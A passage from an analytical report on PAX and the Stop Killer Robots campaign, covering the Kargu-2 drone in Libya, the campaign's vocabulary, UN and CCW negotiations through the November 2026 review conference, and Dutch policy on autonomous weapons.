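The sentence can be read in two ways. The first is that a machine hunted people and attacked them without a human decision, perhaps for the first time. The panel's label for the Kargu supports this reading. The second is that the label describes what the drone can do, and operators may have directed the attacks. The words "remotely engaged" fit this reading better, and the "or" leaves open which aircraft attacked whom. The second reading is safer. The sentence is good evidence that someone used the Kargu-2 in Libya, but poor evidence that it chose its own victims there. Belhaj was careful to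 write only that the drone had been used in Libya, according to the UN.

Wreckage is unlikely to show whether a drone acted alone or under an operator's direction, because the debris can be the same in both cases. Flight records might show this, which is a good argument for the data recorder Belhaj wanted in every Dutch autonomous weapon, but the army that launched the drone would hold those records.

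Even a complete record would not settle whether the Kargu was a killer robot. People could still disagree if it had picked its own targets, with no operator able to intervene, inside an area that a soldier had set beforehand.

| Standard | Would this be acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Dutch cabinet, 2016 | In principle yes, if people had planned the attack properly and it complied with the laws of war |
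| PAX, 2016 | No, because nobody controlled the selection and the attack |
| Belhaj, 2021 | Possibly, if limits on time, area and type of target let the user control the effects |

### "Killer robots" and "arms race"

Some critics object to the campaign's vocabulary. Bijleveld-Schouten stressed to parliament in 2018 that the term "killer robots" did not appear in the European Parliament's resolution. Dutch ministers usually wrote "so-called killer robots" and reserved the term for machines beyond all human control.

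PAX knew that its language was blunt. In its 2015 paper, it mostly used the diplomats' term, lethal autonomous weapon systems, and when it introduced the phrase "kill decision", it said it was putting things in populist terms. The name "killer robots" is easy to understand, but it suggests a walking machine with a mind of its own, whereas the weapons PAX worries about most are small drones with a camera and a list of target characteristics.

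Frans Osinga, an air commodore and professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, questioned whether the weapons were new at all. In *Killer Robots & Just Another Weapon (?)*, Osinga (2019) placed them in a line that runs from the laser-guided bombs and automated defences of the Cold War through fire-and-forget missiles to armed drones, and called this development evolutionary rather than revolutionary. In 2016, PAX had described the weapons both as a "new revolution" in warfare and as the next step on a continuum from armed drones. Osinga's history fairly corrects the first description, but a limit is still needed because, if people give up control in small steps, each step will look much like the one before.

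The phrase "arms race" is harder to defend, because PAX was inconsistent about whether one had begun. In May 2019 it described the race as in its infancy. Six months later Slijper called it "imminent", which implies that it had not yet started. Both reports gave many examples of countries and companies working on more autonomous weapons, but PAX also needed to show that governments were building them in response to one another.

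### Did PAX's position move?

In 2015 PAX wrote that limits on the area and duration of an attack were not sufficient, because people could move into the area after launch. It treated whether people must control each attack or the system as a whole as an open question. In 2016 it insisted on human control at the moment of selection and attack, but its wording still allowed some flexibility, since it said a person must make the final decision over life and death "or at least" control it in a meaningful way. By 2019 it was defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that attack individual targets without meaningful human control, which leaves open whether preset limits could be enough.

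Belhaj accepted such limits in 2021, writing that a weapon may operate by itself for a short period in a small area because its user still controls the effects through restrictions on time, space and type of target. No source shows PAX adopting her view. PAX's own demands changed less in the documented record. It asked for a treaty in 2015, left one out of its formal recommendations to European governments in 2017, and called for one again in 2019.

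The Dutch government changed its position more visibly. In 2016 it saw no need for anyone to be able to intervene after launch. By November 2019 Blok was writing that control had to be more than switching a weapon on and off, and could extend to supervision during the attack if necessary. People would always set the time, the place and the kind of target, and the weapon must not change those limits itself. According to the Tweede Kamer record, ministers told Belhaj in 2021 that the wider loop covered target selection and weapon use as well as the broader planning.

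Blok's list of limits is almost the same as Belhaj's. If PAX accepted them too, it would mostly disagree with governments like the Dutch one about how strict the limits should be and whether a treaty should impose them, which are questions negotiators can work on. But Belhaj's "short" and "small" are no more exact than Blok's answer, and neither of them specifies whether a weapon may search a street or a city, for an hour or a month.

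PAX would also have to give something up. Tighter limits on time and area weaken its practical objection, that the scene may change after launch, but not its moral objection, because an algorithm would still be selecting people, even if only in one street for ten minutes. Limits on the type of target could meet the moral objection only if they ruled out people as targets altogether.

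## What has the campaign achieved, and what has it not?

PAX and its partners founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to get a binding treaty. Thirteen years later, governments have not formally begun to negotiate one. Most governments now say they want binding rules, but the CCW decides by consensus, and in November 2026 Russia refused to let negotiations start there.

### Talks at the UN

UN officials raised the subject before the campaign existed. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study by Blanchard and Goussac (2025), starts its history in 2010, when the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions warned about "lethal robotic technology". Human Rights Watch, another founder of the campaign, and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty in November 2012. In April 2013 the next rapporteur, Christof Heyns, asked governments to declare national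 moratoriums. Later that year Brazil and France suggested that the CCW take up the subject, and its members agreed to hold expert talks.

Informal meetings began in 2014. The Group of Governmental Experts replaced them in 2017 and adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. Governments agreed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as to all others, and that people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. A government could accept all 11 principles and still buy any weapon it considered lawful, and governments did not agree on whether to follow the principles with a treaty, a political declaration or nothing.

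In 2022 governments also put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote. It passed its first on the subject in 2023. On 6 November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted one for the third year running, with 156 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign is now called. The resolution called on the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It did not start negotiations, so a government could vote for it without committing itself to a treaty.

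UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. He and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly appealed for one in 2023, and UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* records that delegates were still quoting the appeal two years later. ThePrint reported that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, said in March 2026 that governments would realistically miss the deadline.

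His group finished its work on 5 September 2026 with a report that all the participating states accepted. They agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, on the need for human control and judgement to comply with the law, and on restrictions for systems that cannot comply. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version drops references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system's behaviour can be predicted and explained. The omission of design and development matters most for PAX's work on companies, because rules that cover only the use of a weapon put no direct duty on the firm that builds it.

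### How many states want a treaty?

In August 2019, 28 states were calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put the number of countries in favour of a binding instrument at 130. The later count is broader because it includes any state that wants legally binding rules, even rules that would allow most autonomous weapons within limits, so support has not necessarily grown almost fivefold.

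A better measure is the number of states that say they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. There were 46 in November 2025, after Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*. By September 2026 there were 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

| What governments had said or done | Number | Date |
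|---|---|---|
| Called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons | 28 | August 2019 |
| Said they were ready to negotiate from the CCW draft | 46 | November 2025 |
| Voted for the resolution in the General Assembly's committee | 156 | November 2025 |
| Supported a binding instrument of some kind | 130 | August 2026 |
| Said they were ready to negotiate from the CCW draft | 76 | September 2026 |

The campaign keeps most of these counts itself, and Human Rights Watch relied on it for the figure of 70. The campaign does not seem to have inflated them. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, which reported that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban around the time of the review conference. But the states missing from the lists include several of those most able to build the weapons.

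### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and the campaign wanted it to produce a mandate to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates carried on informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

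Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, during the week of drafting, a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, every important part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed on. The draft now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

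On Friday afternoon delegates saw a new proposal for a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Few knew what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given him no instructions to accept any negotiations.

The majority then gave way in stages. It first replaced the protocol with an instrument that would have binding and non-binding parts and be presumed to be a protocol, then dropped that presumption. In the text at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. both were out of the text, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts are to report back in 2028, and states have not decided whether the instrument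 will be binding.

The previous mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", so governments have moved from drafting elements to drafting the instrument itself. That is some progress, and the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. But any state can still block the result in 2028, as Russia did this time.

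Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Russia forced the last changes, but the American proposal would not have led to a treaty either. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Because Russia was refusing to negotiate at all, none of these governments had to cast the deciding veto. If Russia had changed its mind, they might just have objected openly. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Creutz (2026) attributes the great powers' reluctance to their rivalry, since each wants to avoid limits on a technology that could give it a military advantage.

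The conference failed by the campaign's own standard. In August, Stop Killer Robots had written that nothing less than negotiations would be acceptable and that a year was long enough to complete them. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said after the conference that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The campaign also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the expert group's draft did not contain, so even the treaty that the majority wanted might have disappointed the campaign.

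Løvold quotes van Rooijen and the president of the Future of Life Institute on the outcome, but nobody from PAX. In September 2025, PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* had called on states to start negotiating a treaty that requires human control over the use of force. That month, PAX employee Roos Boer addressed the Geneva meeting on behalf of the whole campaign. When PAX speaks for the coalition, any effect of its own is almost impossible to separate from the coalition's.

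### A treaty without the great powers

Løvold concludes that states wanting rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. Governments have done this before, agreeing treaties that banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through separate negotiations in which no opponent had a veto. Russia, China and the United States have joined neither treaty.

The campaign had also suggested a route within the convention. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority agrees, now at least 65 states, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all countries. Seventy members already say they want negotiations, which would be enough if they all backed the proposal. But Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, so opponents could demand consensus again at the end. A separate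 treaty, or one that the General Assembly decides to negotiate by majority vote, would avoid this problem.

Dutch politicians argued about a separate treaty in October 2022, in the parliamentary debate at which Jasper van Dijk quoted PAX's Jip van Dort. Belhaj wanted the Netherlands to begin a parallel process with willing countries. She thought they could later press the others through sanctions and trade agreements, and cited cluster munitions as an example of what persistence can achieve. According to the Tweede Kamer record, Wopke Hoekstra, then foreign minister, replied that a ban makes sense only if almost every country signs it and others can check that they comply. The Christian Democrat Boswijk feared that countries keeping to a treaty would be defenceless if an enemy left it, and pointed to the collapse of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

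Boswijk's fear looks more serious now that several European states have withdrawn from the landmine treaty over threats from Russia. A treaty that only willing states join can still change how they behave for many years. But it has the least effect on members that feel most threatened, and they are the most likely to want autonomous weapons.

The comparison with landmines has another weakness. Campaigners against mines could show the public thousands of people who had lost limbs, and governments could count and destroy their stockpiled mines, which they can't do with software. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that early calls for rules on autonomous weapons met with little urgency because they concerned future technology, and because existing systems had caused no public outrage.

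It is also unclear how many governments would walk out of the CCW. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted binding rules, but they softened their positions in the last hours because, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing. Accepting a weak text in Geneva doesn't prevent them from starting another process, but it suggests that in November they still preferred a poor agreement that included the great powers to an open break.

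### Dutch policy since 2021

The Dutch government changed its position more than most. In June 2022 the cabinet accepted the December 2021 advice of the AIV and CAVV and agreed to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It also adopted the councils' criteria for building meaningful human control into the choice of targets. Boswijk noted in the October debate that Kamp had still been reluctant a year earlier.

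The new policy was narrow. Hoekstra said the ban would cover totally autonomous weapons that violate international law. He thought such a ban worth seeking, whereas Blok, as foreign minister in 2019, had seen no need for one because he considered these weapons already illegal. Kajsa Ollongren, the defence minister, said that the Netherlands owned no weapons of this kind and that any ban had to exclude the Patriot. The cabinet's proposal therefore did not require the armed forces to give up any weapons they had. Hoekstra also rejected the Red Cross's proposal, raised by Van Dijk, that autonomous weapons should never target people. He preferred to keep to the distinction in the laws of war between combatants and everyone else.

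It is unclear how much of this was PAX's doing. Hoekstra told parliament that the cabinet greatly valued the contribution of PAX, the Red Cross and others and wanted to reach the same goal, but was deliberately taking another route, through the CCW and the UN. His remark shows that he knew PAX's position, but not that PAX had changed his. He was answering a question about non-governmental organisations, and a minister would probably be polite about them in any case.

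The evidence for the advisers' influence is much stronger. The cabinet announced its new policy in a formal response to their report and took the policy's criteria from that report. The ICRC's May 2021 call for binding rules may also have helped. A new cabinet took office in January 2022, with Ollongren, a member of Belhaj's party, as defence minister. Allies also mattered. Hoekstra named France, Germany, Spain, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Italy as the Netherlands' closest partners on the subject, and parliament had asked for close cooperation with NATO. No source shows that scientists' warnings directly prompted the change.

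PAX had been asking for a treaty since at least 2015, and the cabinet had repeatedly refused, so PAX's lobbying was not enough by itself. It may have helped indirectly, by keeping parliament's attention on the subject or by persuading the advisers. Members of parliament used PAX's arguments in 2016 and 2022, which is some evidence that it influenced parliament. No source shows that PAX changed the advisers' minds.

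Dutch diplomats have since been at the centre of the talks. In den Bosch chaired the expert group, and in September 2026 the government welcomed its report as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). A chair has to find wording every state will accept, so we can infer little from his role about which rules the Netherlands wanted. Mako described the country in 2026 as one of the more reserved European states, which suggests that its 2022 commitment had not made it a leading advocate of a treaty. No source shows whether the Dutch delegation backed a binding protocol in November 2026.

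### Weapons already in use

Armies began to use autonomous weapons while diplomats argued over wording. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, published in August 2026, described them as "already a reality" and spreading fast. Four years earlier, Ollongren had told parliament that the technology did not exist yet, but she meant machines that think for themselves and escape human control, while the ICRC included far simpler weapons.

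Stop Killer Robots says armies are deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It also mentions harm to civilians from American use of AI in Iran and Israeli use in Gaza, but lists these under military AI more broadly. Software that suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon if an officer decides on each attack, although an officer who approves its suggestions without checking them may have little more control than over an autonomous weapon. The treaty the campaign wants might not cover such software.

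The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the review conference. The campaign had hoped to get a ban before armies came to depend on these weapons, as states had done with blinding lasers, but for some types it is now too late. Negotiators would have to ask governments to give up or restrict weapons their soldiers are using, which is harder. But campaigners can now point to real attacks, which they could not do in 2013.

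The number of supportive governments has grown, but this has so far made little visible difference on the battlefield, and there is no sign that the campaign slowed the spread of these weapons. It would be unfair to expect much, since armies at war adopt whatever helps them and no treaty was in force to stop them.

### Evidence of the campaign's effect

Blanchard and Goussac based their study on confidential interviews with campaigners and with officials from every UN regional group. They wanted to compare governments' options, not measure the campaign's influence, so their history gives the order of events but not their causes. Human Rights Watch called for a treaty a year before the CCW took up the subject, which fits the view that campaigners put it on the agenda. But a UN rapporteur had raised the subject two years before that call, and Brazil and France made their suggestion after Heyns's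 report. States might well have begun talks without a campaign, though perhaps somewhat later.

In July 2013 the campaign published a report on its outreach to governments about Heyns's findings, and Blanchard and Goussac cite this report for the part that Brazil and France played. The report is evidence that the campaign was in contact with the governments that mattered, though it comes from the campaign itself.

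Their interviews are also a reason to be careful with counts of supporters. Officials privately weighed considerations such as relations with allies, timing, and which countries would join, but rarely mentioned them in the public debate. A government that tells the campaign it wants a treaty may therefore have reasons that have little to do with campaigners, and may not be willing to give up much to get one.

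Russia's hostility could suggest that campaigners have some influence, but it is weak evidence that this campaign in particular worried Russia. In November 2024 Russia would accept the rules for the CCW's annual meeting only if states restricted observers, and the meeting went ahead informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*). But Russia has also obstructed civil society in other disarmament talks, and in 2026 it kept out the European Union along with the campaigners.

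The most promising case to study is the rise from 46 to 76 states between November 2025 and September 2026. Stop Killer Robots was lobbying for this change, but the ICRC and the Secretary-General were also pressing governments, the expert group's mandate was running out, and autonomous weapons were in the news from Ukraine. A researcher could ask officials from the 30 states that joined who had approached them and what changed their position, then compare their answers with those of similar governments that did not join.
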